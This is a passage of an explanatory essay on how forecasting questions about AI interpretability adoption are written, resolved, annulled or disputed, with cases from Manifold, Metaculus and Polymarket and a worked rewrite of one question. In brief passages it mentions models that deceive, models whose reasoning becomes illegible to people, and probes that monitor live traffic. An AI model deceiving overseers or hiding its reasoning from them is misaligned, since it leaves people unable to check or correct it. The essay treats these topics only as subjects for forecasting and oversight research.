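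These events rightly did not register in the markets on understanding, because a probe can work without anyone understanding the model or even the probe itself. One of the best probe designs in the Gemini tests came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. Late in the process, comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" appeared in the programs. Kramár and colleagues found these comments hard to understand and blamed them on a prompt that had asked for crazy suggestions. The final design performed about as well as the one the researchers had designed themselves.

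## Which questions were annulled, found ambiguous or left without a judge?

None of the 21 interpretability questions is known to have been annulled or resolved as ambiguous or N/A. Some are not due to resolve for years, such as the Metaculus paper count that runs until February 2031. The six that have resolved all had answers that were easy to check, even the market on OpenAI's weights, which no longer had an active creator.

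Manifold's reliance on creators to resolve markets also makes cancellations rarer. Yudkowsky, for example, can use his "personal judgment" (the phrase on Manifold's page) to resolve his market to yes or no even if most traders think the test is incoherent.

The only interpretability market in which a trader is known to have asked for an N/A resolution is Kendiukhov's on GPT-2, whose title and criteria describe different things. The commenter who recommended N/A thought the market might "work a little" because Manifold had brought back loans, which let traders borrow against mana tied up in open markets. Loans make it easier to wait, but the market still has no way to resolve no.

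Market creators can also plan for an N/A. Some Manifold users create markets of the form "If X happens, will Y happen?", which resolve N/A if X never happens. In a 2024 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a user with several such markets was alarmed by Manifold's plan to tighten its resolution rules and asked whether a moderator would now have to cancel each one.

### Four markets with no recorded outcome

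Four Manifold markets should have closed by now. The one on categories of solved problems probably lacks an outcome only because the stored copy is old. It was due to close and resolve at 12:32 a.m. on January 1, 2025, ten minutes before its companion market on the share of problems solved.

The companion did resolve that day. Its creator wrote code and found 29 solved problems, 28 in a Google spreadsheet and one only in a second online table. That is 14.5% of 200, but the creator rounded down to 14% to match the spreadsheet, according to a comment on Manifold. The criteria had named the second table as the main source, so 14.5% would have followed them more closely. Nobody seems to have objected, and the market had only M222 in trades.

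Each problem's number shows its category, so anyone with that list could have sorted the problems within minutes. For example, when a trader asked about "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, the reply on Manifold pointed to problem 5.4, under training dynamics. The criteria allowed an N/A if the distribution was impossible to find out, which was evidently not the case.

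The poll on superposition is more likely to be stuck. If its creator has left Manifold, moderators can't look up the answer, because there isn't one until somebody holds a vote. They could run the poll themselves or judge the evidence the creator listed, but the criteria don't authorise either. The market could therefore resolve as N/A even if researchers broadly agreed about superposition.

A different problem with the market on physics papers is the work needed to resolve it. If a sample of the kind promised on Manifold showed that 15% of papers qualified, the creator could safely resolve the market to no. If it showed 70%, the creator would have to check every month for one in which 80% qualified. At 30 papers a month and five minutes a paper, checking a full year would take 30 hours. The market traded at 10%, so traders evidently expected the share to be low enough for one sample to settle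 the question.

The fourth, Conmy's market on Anthropic's training method, is still waiting for someone to run the study it depends on.

A question can resolve late without anything having gone wrong. Metaculus resolved its two-year paper count in April 2023, two months after the counting period ended. If the six-year count has the same delay, it will resolve around the end of February 2027.

### A comparison from outside interpretability: the Winograd contest

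An older AI question, about the Winograd Schema Challenge, shows how a cancellation can happen. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit inside the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase.

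The format seemed ideal for measuring progress. IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* quotes the argument that a multiple-choice test prevents the evasions that work in a Turing test, where a program tries to pass as human in conversation.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes the contest held in July 2016, which had four contestants. The first round had 60 problems, taken from literature instead of written as schemas, and the best program got 58% right. It needed 90% to reach the second round, so the organisers did not hold one.

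That December, Metaculus asked in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) whether the next contest would show "significant progress". The organisers had expected to hold it at AAAI 2018, a large AI conference in early February, and forecasting closed on 10 February. In June, Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. The community had given yes a 33% chance, and none of the 72 forecasters received a score.

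No explanation from Metaculus has turned up, but the most likely reason is that there was no contest to judge. Commonsense Reasoning, the contest's website, describes it as "offered" in 2018, but Davis and colleagues write that it ran only once, in 2016. Its sponsor, the speech-software company Nuance Communications, later withdrew its support and the $25,000 prize. Under its current rules, Metaculus would probably annul the question, because the facts were clear and the question's assumption was false.

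The same thing seems to have happened with the next contest. Three days after the ruling, Anthony (2018) asked *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema challenge*. The community predicted 88.7%, and this question also resolved as ambiguous, on the last day of 2020.

AI had improved greatly in the meantime. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a program had reached 90.1% on Winograd schemas by November 2019, compared with about 95% for people. The forecast of 88.7% was only 1.4 percentage points below the program's score, although the program was tested on published schemas rather than in a contest.

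A suitable test also existed. Davis had written 60 schemas for the second round of the 2016 contest, and nobody published them. A question about the best score on those schemas would not have needed a sponsor, but Davis would still have had to run the test.

Even a clear resolution would have been weak evidence of common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning. The survey cites a finding that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in a standard collection. One sentence describes a tree crashing through a roof and continues, "Now, I have to get it repaired." A program can pick the roof as the meaning of "it" because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.

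Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would decide, before 2026, that some model's training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. Metaculus annulled the question even though the community forecast was 90%. This may be because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that made companies report models above that threshold. The strict question on detecting deception uses the same threshold but also accepts a lab's flagship model, so it could resolve without anyone knowing how much computation a model had used.

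### How often do questions fail?

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. They report a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI system.

The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions. AI agents then rated each draft, and the system kept only those with the top rating for quality, for clarity and for being possible to resolve automatically. After removing duplicates, it had 1,499 questions left, about one in nine of the drafts. They covered subjects such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, and most had deadlines at the end of 2025.

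To measure the failure rate, the researchers had an expert forecaster carefully resolve a random sample of 100 of the questions. The expert found three that should be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the other two named sources that did not publish the required figures.

The estimate is 3.9%, slightly above 3%, because the researchers started from the assumption that every failure rate was equally likely. In effect, this adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample, giving 4 ÷ 102. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

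The paper contains other measures of failure, and they disagree.

| Who judged | Questions | Found flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, resolving the questions | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| AI agents, resolving the questions | 1,499 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Expert forecasters, rating the questions | 149 | 12 | 8% |
| Metaculus, historical rate | – | – | About 8% |

The AI agents' figure is far too low. They caught only one of the three failures the expert found, and if the true rate is 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled. The experts' ratings cast more doubt on the comparison with Metaculus. They rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully, or 8%, the same rate the paper gives for Metaculus. However, the ratings were only predictions, and some of those questions might have resolved without trouble.

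If the system's true failure rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer failures only about 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The differences between the two sets of questions are a better reason for doubt. Bosse and colleagues do not show how they calculated the Metaculus rate or which years it covers. Their own questions ran for about three months at most, while some on Metaculus run for a decade, leaving much more time for sponsors, data sources and government policies to disappear.

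Interpretability questions would probably do worse than the AI-written ones. Bosse and colleagues found it especially hard to verify that something had not happened when few people would have reported it, such as the EU or Italy publishing a tender for an undersea cable extension. It is even harder to verify whether a lab has quietly put a probe into a product.

It is unsurprising that no interpretability questions were cancelled. At a failure rate of 8%, the chance that all six resolved questions avoid cancellation is 0.92⁶, or about 61%. Across all 21 questions, the chance of at least one failure would be 83%.

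### Who pays for a bad ruling?

On Manifold, traders wronged by a bad ruling lose play money, and the market's creator mainly risks their own reputation. The creator may also profit, because Manifold lets people bet in markets they will judge. Manifold cofounder Grugett recalled that nearly everyone thought this was crazy when the company was starting, including partners at the startup investor Y Combinator.

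*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a 2023 market whose creator, Quinesweeper, placed larger and larger bets on yes. It was Quinesweeper's first market, and some traders feared that Quinesweeper planned to resolve it to yes whatever happened. Manifold's team promised to correct a false resolution. The sums were tiny, and another user's bets of about M300, then equivalent to $3, were enough to make the price spike.

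The staff who resolve Metaculus questions are separate from the forecasters, who usually have only points at stake. For someone who forecast 80% throughout, a wrong ruling could lower their score by 200 points. If the question is annulled, they lose the time they spent on it and any credit for being right.

The same ambiguity costs more when people bet real money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a January 2026 dispute over whether the United States would invade Venezuela, a question on which people had bet cryptocurrency on Polymarket. On 3 January, US forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". But Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The market resolved to no because the United States did not seem to be trying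 to hold territory.

Someone who bought 1,000 YES shares at 40 cents would have lost $400 under this ruling and gained $600 under the opposite one. A Manifold creator could have resolved such a case to 50%, and Metaculus could have declared it ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten describes this as an honest case of unclear rules.

Owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, rather than Polymarket's staff, formally decide disputed outcomes by vote. Those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, whether or not the majority is right. The true answer is usually the safest guess about how others will vote, but it wasn't in an earlier market on a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine. Traders who held Yes pushed for a vote while Polymarket's employees were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch, and Polymarket then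 changed its recommendation to match the vote. The market resolved to Yes although there was no final deal.

Kalshi, a US exchange, leaves the decision to its staff, which avoids such campaigns but not disputes. In a market on how many people had watched the Oscars, staff used the first figure in the *New York Times*, even though the newspaper published a higher one the next day. Traders who had bet on the correct number lost.

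Large bets can also lead people to corrupt the source that settles a market. A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured, and the market resolved to yes. The institute called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member. Many interpretability questions rely on an AI lab's own announcements, but only a few thousand mana are at stake, so nobody has much reason to tamper with an announcement.

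## What do these cases teach about wording?

A question can resolve without trouble and still be poor evidence of adoption. Nine rules would have prevented most of the problems in the record.

| Rule | The case behind it |
|---|---|
| Name the stage of adoption | The known deployments support four different answers to when interpretability entered products, from May 2024 to June 2026. |
| List the methods that count, and rule on plain probes | Nabeshima could credit a lab's probes with $200 million in revenue or with nothing. |
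| Fix a date, not an event such as "the next paper" | Google DeepMind's next major statement on SAEs was a set of informal notes, so it was unclear whether Casper's eight predictions applied to it. |
| Specify which documents are evidence and what happens if a lab stays silent | A no in Mira's weights market required that no listed organisation had received the weights, which outsiders couldn't verify. |
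| State the baseline | A better ordinary probe could often match the kind of SAE probe that had won Anthropic's test on biology misuse. |
| Set a threshold that leaves the outcome uncertain | Mowshowitz's market required eight of ten accomplishments, so even four successes on the seven hard ones would have meant a no. |
| Make the title and criteria agree | Kendiukhov's title promises a percentage of GPT-2, but the criteria allow only a yes. |
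| Name a judge, a substitute and a fallback outcome | Mira's account no longer existed when the weights market was due. |
| Bar the judge from trading | Yudkowsky had to sell his NO shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. |

Precise wording can be harder than it looks because ordinary verbs leave the stage of adoption unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a robotaxi company, could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

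Methods that nobody had in mind also turn up after trading starts. In November 2025, a trader asked the creator of a Manifold market on AI reasoning about models that pass data through the same weights several times. The creator took a quick look and thought they would count. The description of a similar Manifold market, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, instead included a technical definition and a list of rulings. That was more helpful to traders, though only one had joined by July 2025.

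Questions need an explicit rule for how to count a lab's silence, because Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats a question as being about the true answer, not what a particular source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. If a lab keeps its safeguards secret, administrators can't find out the true answer. Metaculus (2025) avoided this problem by asking whether any frontier model would be "publicly and unambiguously known" to do much of its reasoning in something other than natural language, so silence meant no. The question resolved no in May 2025, after 14 forecasters had given yes an 18% chance.

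Depending on a source's choice of words is also risky. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket question, with over $100 million in bets, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most news organisations avoided calling the jacket he wore to the Pope's funeral a suit, but some later used the word for similar outfits. The people voting on the outcome switched sides several times before settling on no. A question that depended on whether a lab called its filter "interpretability" could be hard to resolve for the same reason.

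A threshold can make a question's answer depend on unimportant exceptions. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to forecasting technical subjects, gives the example of asking when AI could do 100% of jobs. The answer might be very different for 99.999%, because a few odd jobs could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. The guide also warns about questions that depend on whether anyone tries. A forecast of when a program would become superhuman at the video game Angry Birds depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would build one. Conmy's market on Anthropic's training method has the same weakness because it depends on someone running the study.

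Manifold advises moderators to give market creators the benefit of the doubt the first time they profit heavily from their own ambiguous ruling, unless the ruling is obviously fraudulent. Zvi Mowshowitz's rules for his own markets are stricter. He does not trade in his subjective markets until the minute he resolves them, and if he has traded in any of his other markets, he refers serious disputes to a neutral third party.

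### Rewriting one question

A question such as "Will a major lab use interpretability in production by the end of 2028?" would already resolve yes if plain probes counted, because Anthropic confirmed in June 2026 that a probe screens all traffic to Fable 5. Its author would need to exclude plain probes or require something more than one lab using them.

| Step | Ambiguity removed | Repair | Cost in relevance |
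|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which methods are "interpretability"? | Count SAE features, steering and edits to an identified circuit; exclude plain probes and ordinary fine-tuning | Ignores the method that labs are known to use in products |
| 2 | Which labs are "major"? | List five companies | Ignores newcomers and Chinese labs |
| 3 | What is "use in production"? | The method acts on ordinary users' requests in a named public product for 30 days in a row | Ignores audits before release and short trials |
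| 4 | When must the use occur? | Between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2028 | Ignores anything that ended in 2026 |
| 5 | Who has to confirm it? | The company, in an official publication; silence means no | Measures openness as well as use |
| 6 | Must the method beat a baseline? | No | A yes could come from a method that works worse than a simple one |
| 7 | How many labs are enough? | One | A yes would not show that the practice had spread |

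The second step has no good solution. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that a list of today's leading labs may soon be out of date. He and his colleagues instead count a lab as leading if, within the past two years, it has trained a model using at least 1% as much computation as the largest training run up to that point. This definition would include a newcomer, but it requires good records of the largest training runs. Those might not exist in 2028, while a fixed list, though cruder, would still be easy to check.

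The author needs a rough forecast for the last step. If each of the five companies has an independent 10% chance of qualifying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring two companies would lower it to about 8%, and the question would tend to resolve no whether the field was advancing slowly or fairly quickly.

After these repairs, the question might read:

> **Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI confirm using interpretability beyond plain probes in a live product during 2027–2028?** This resolves YES if one of these companies, or a company that takes it over, states in an official publication that a qualifying method acted on ordinary users' requests in a named public product. The method must have done so for at least 30 consecutive days between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2028 (UTC). System cards, papers, company posts and regulatory filings count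 if they appear by March 31, 2029. Sparse autoencoder features, steering and edits to an identified circuit qualify, but classifiers trained directly on activations and ordinary fine-tuning do not. The method may run on a second model inside the product, and it does not have to beat any other method. Without such a statement, the question resolves NO, even if other evidence points to secret use. [Judge] decides, or [substitute] if [judge] does not respond within 14 days. Neither may trade. If neither decides by April 30, 2029, the question resolves NO.

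The last paragraph is written for Manifold, where the author can't rely on N/A as a fallback. The sentences about judges would have to be removed for Metaculus, which resolves its own questions.

Each condition makes the question clearer but also makes it easier to miss a real case of adoption. Suppose a lab adopts a qualifying method and has a 70% chance of disclosing it. In its disclosure, the lab must also make four details clear: the kind of method, the product, the ordinary users and the 30 days. If each detail has a 90% chance of being clear, independently of the others, the question would resolve yes in only 46% of such cases (0.7 × 0.9⁴).

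### Three borderline events

The best time to find gaps in a question's wording is before it opens, because Metaculus strongly discourages changes afterwards. Three hypothetical events show how well this draft would work.

If one of the five companies reports in May 2028 that its misuse filter feeds a classifier both raw activations and SAE features, the draft doesn't settle whether the filter counts, because it accepts SAE features but excludes classifiers trained directly on activations. The author could add that a mixed system qualifies if the company reports that the SAE features improved it. Otherwise, a lab could make the question resolve yes by adding SAE features that contribute nothing.

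Suppose a large retailer buys one of the five companies in 2027. For years the retailer has used an SAE to remove personal data from customers' messages, much as Rakuten does, and it describes the filter in a company post. The draft question would resolve yes, although no AI lab has changed what it does. *Best practices for question writing* calls this a spurious resolution and gives a similar example. If the US government nationalised Ford to save its car factories, a question about nationalising an "AI lab" might resolve yes because Ford also does research on self-driving cars. Requiring the product's main model to come from the listed company would fix the draft.

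In February 2029, a former employee tells a newspaper that a listed company steered its chatbot throughout 2028. The company declines to comment. Under the draft wording, the question clearly resolves no, which is wrong if the employee is right. Mira's weights market would have resolved to 50% in a comparable case, provided the evidence was credible. That rule comes closer to the truth, but it requires someone to judge the employee's credibility.

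The wording needs one more sentence for each of the first two events. Another sentence can't fix the third, because any rule that accepts leaks makes the outcome depend on someone's judgement again.

As a partial remedy, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining them into an index. This question could have two companions, one on how many of the five companies will confirm that a plain probe screens live traffic, and one on whether any of them will publish a comparison in which the method beats a text classifier. A yes on the original question would then be easier to interpret. But each question takes effort to write and resolve, and Sempere notes that a set of very similar questions can be dull to forecast.

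### Precise criteria or a trusted judge?

*Systematizing Epistemics*, by David Manheim, compares this choice to a dispute in accounting. One school sets detailed rules beforehand, while the other states principles and leaves more decisions until a case comes up. Manheim thinks forecasting often relies too much on rules written in advance, especially for long-term questions.

One of Manheim's examples is a question on whether Democrats will pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is very precise, but it would resolve no if Congress passed the same measures in another bill. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" comes closer to what people want to know, but people could argue over which bills are similar enough. Manheim would follow the wording when it is clear and the author's intent when it is ambiguous. A reader objected that people often disagree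 about whether wording is clear.

Two markets on open-source AI show how much the second approach depends on the judge. Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* had 118 traders and criteria that included real-world use, prestige and "random Twitter hive minding". After the year ended, the creator considered resolving it to 25%, taking the open models' 30% share of output on one service and subtracting five points for lower prestige. A trader called this a little arbitrary. The market eventually resolved to 7%, so 1,000 YES shares paid M70 instead of the M250 they would have paid at 25%.

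The other Manifold market was about whether the AI researcher Yann LeCun was right that open-source AI would become unbeatable. Its criteria were also loose, but the creator had written that it would resolve no if the answer was unclear. It resolved no on 1 January 2026, with 403 traders. The creator still had to use judgement, but traders knew in advance how an unclear case would resolve.

A judge can also pass a decision to someone else. In November 2025, the creator of a small Manifold market on cheaper reasoning models was ready to resolve it to yes, but then became unsure whether the model in question met the criteria and asked moderators to decide. The market resolved to no five days later.

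There is little evidence on which school produces better forecasts. Grugett, the Manifold cofounder, accepted a comparison in which Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.111 and Manifold 0.168, where lower is better. He replied that Manifold had more than 130,000 user-created markets. The two sites' questions differ in subject and difficulty, so we can't attribute the gap to how they choose judges.

Whether a question about interpretability should rely on precise criteria or a judge depends on its subject. Using interpretability in a product leaves documents behind, at least when the lab is open about it, so precise criteria can capture most of what matters. But nobody can list in advance every form that a new insight into a language model might take, so a question about understanding probably has to rely on a judge. Its writer can at least make the judge's decisions more predictable.

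### Charles Foster's market on opaque reasoning

Charles Foster tried to combine the two approaches in Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?*, a market on models whose weights anyone can download. It would resolve yes if models whose reasoning people can't read overtook models with legible reasoning during 2025.

Foster's examples of illegible reasoning included repeated processing inside the network with nothing written down, strings of nonsense, and language used in ways no person would use it. Ordinary written reasoning counted as legible even if the company hid it from users, and so did answering directly without repeated processing.

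For the market to resolve yes, traders had to post links showing that an open-weight model relying on illegible reasoning had beaten the best ones with legible reasoning on two standard reasoning benchmarks. Foster promised to investigate any such claim and try to report back within a week. He could add benchmarks to his list but planned to be conservative. Without two qualifying results by the end of the year, the market would resolve no.

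He also planned to decide according to his best understanding of the situation if there was still "substantial confusion or disagreement" about the evidence when the year ended. Because this gave him discretion, he promised not to trade.

This market is better than most of the markets on understanding because it has a baseline, a deadline, a default and a disinterested judge. However, it has no substitute judge, and its rule for disagreements specifies who decides but not how they should decide. Manifold's AI summaries of later clarifications can also be unclear. The one dated 1 April 2025, that "the ordering of the model's latent space" does not affect the criteria, is hard to understand without the comment it summarises.

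The market's price was 48% in December 2024, with 11 traders, and 29% in July 2025, with 24. No later copy has been found, so we don't know how the market resolved or whether Foster had to use his rule. Metaculus resolved the similar question as No in May 2025, but that result is a poor guide to this market because the Metaculus question covered frontier models in general and had a deadline seven months earlier.

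Rules like Foster's also affect what a price means. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 20% chance of a dispute that nobody can settle. The fair price of a YES share then depends on the fallback:

| If the dispute lasts | Fair price of a YES share |
|---|---|
| The market resolves no | M0.30 |
| The market resolves N/A and traders get their stakes back | M0.375 |
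| The market resolves to 50% | M0.40 |
| The judge decides, and would choose yes in 60% of disputes | M0.42 |

Traders can calculate the first three prices from their beliefs about AI, but for the fourth they also need a view of the judge.

### A council of experts

A group of judges could be less erratic than one. In a list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Arb Research proposed a "resolution council" to give its best estimate when no other source could settle a question.

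One entry is about whether anyone will, by 2025, 2030 or 2050, have used interpretability methods alone to correctly predict that a large AI model would misbehave. The model must have cost more than $10 million to train, in 2023 dollars. The council would estimate that cost and decide what counts as an interpretability method. The entry's only guidance on methods is that inspecting neurons and activations would qualify, while running the model to see what it does would not.

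Arb gave this question its highest rating for importance and marked it as suitable for a forecasting tournament. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series* describes questions on subjects including frontier models, labs' safety teams and the EU's AI Act, which Metaculus later developed from part of the list. No Metaculus version of the interpretability question has turned up.

The entry is closer to the purpose of interpretability than a count of papers. A council could still rule if it lost one member, and it could also be more accurate than a single judge. If each member has an 80% chance of ruling correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three would be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But researchers in one small field read the same papers and often know each other, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes. Members might also work for the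 labs whose methods they were judging, and barring them from trading would not remove that conflict of interest.

A council could even rule on experiments that nobody has run. Parallel Forecast, a forecasting project, set up a trial council of volunteer AI researchers partly for this purpose. Its example question was whether a given year's technology could produce a superhuman Othello player, even if nobody built one. A council could also have estimated what Conmy's study would find, though its estimate would be much weaker evidence than the study.

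Expert time is the main obstacle. Bosse and colleagues found that a forecaster needed 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully, even with help from AI. At that rate, five council members would spend a combined total of more than an hour on each question, and judging whether a method had really predicted a model's misbehaviour would take far longer.

AI judges would be cheaper. In the same study, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. The expert checked a sample of 100 questions and found two wrong answers and two missed annulments. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. This would be a particular problem for questions about private use, where a judge must often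 recognise that the available evidence can't settle the question.
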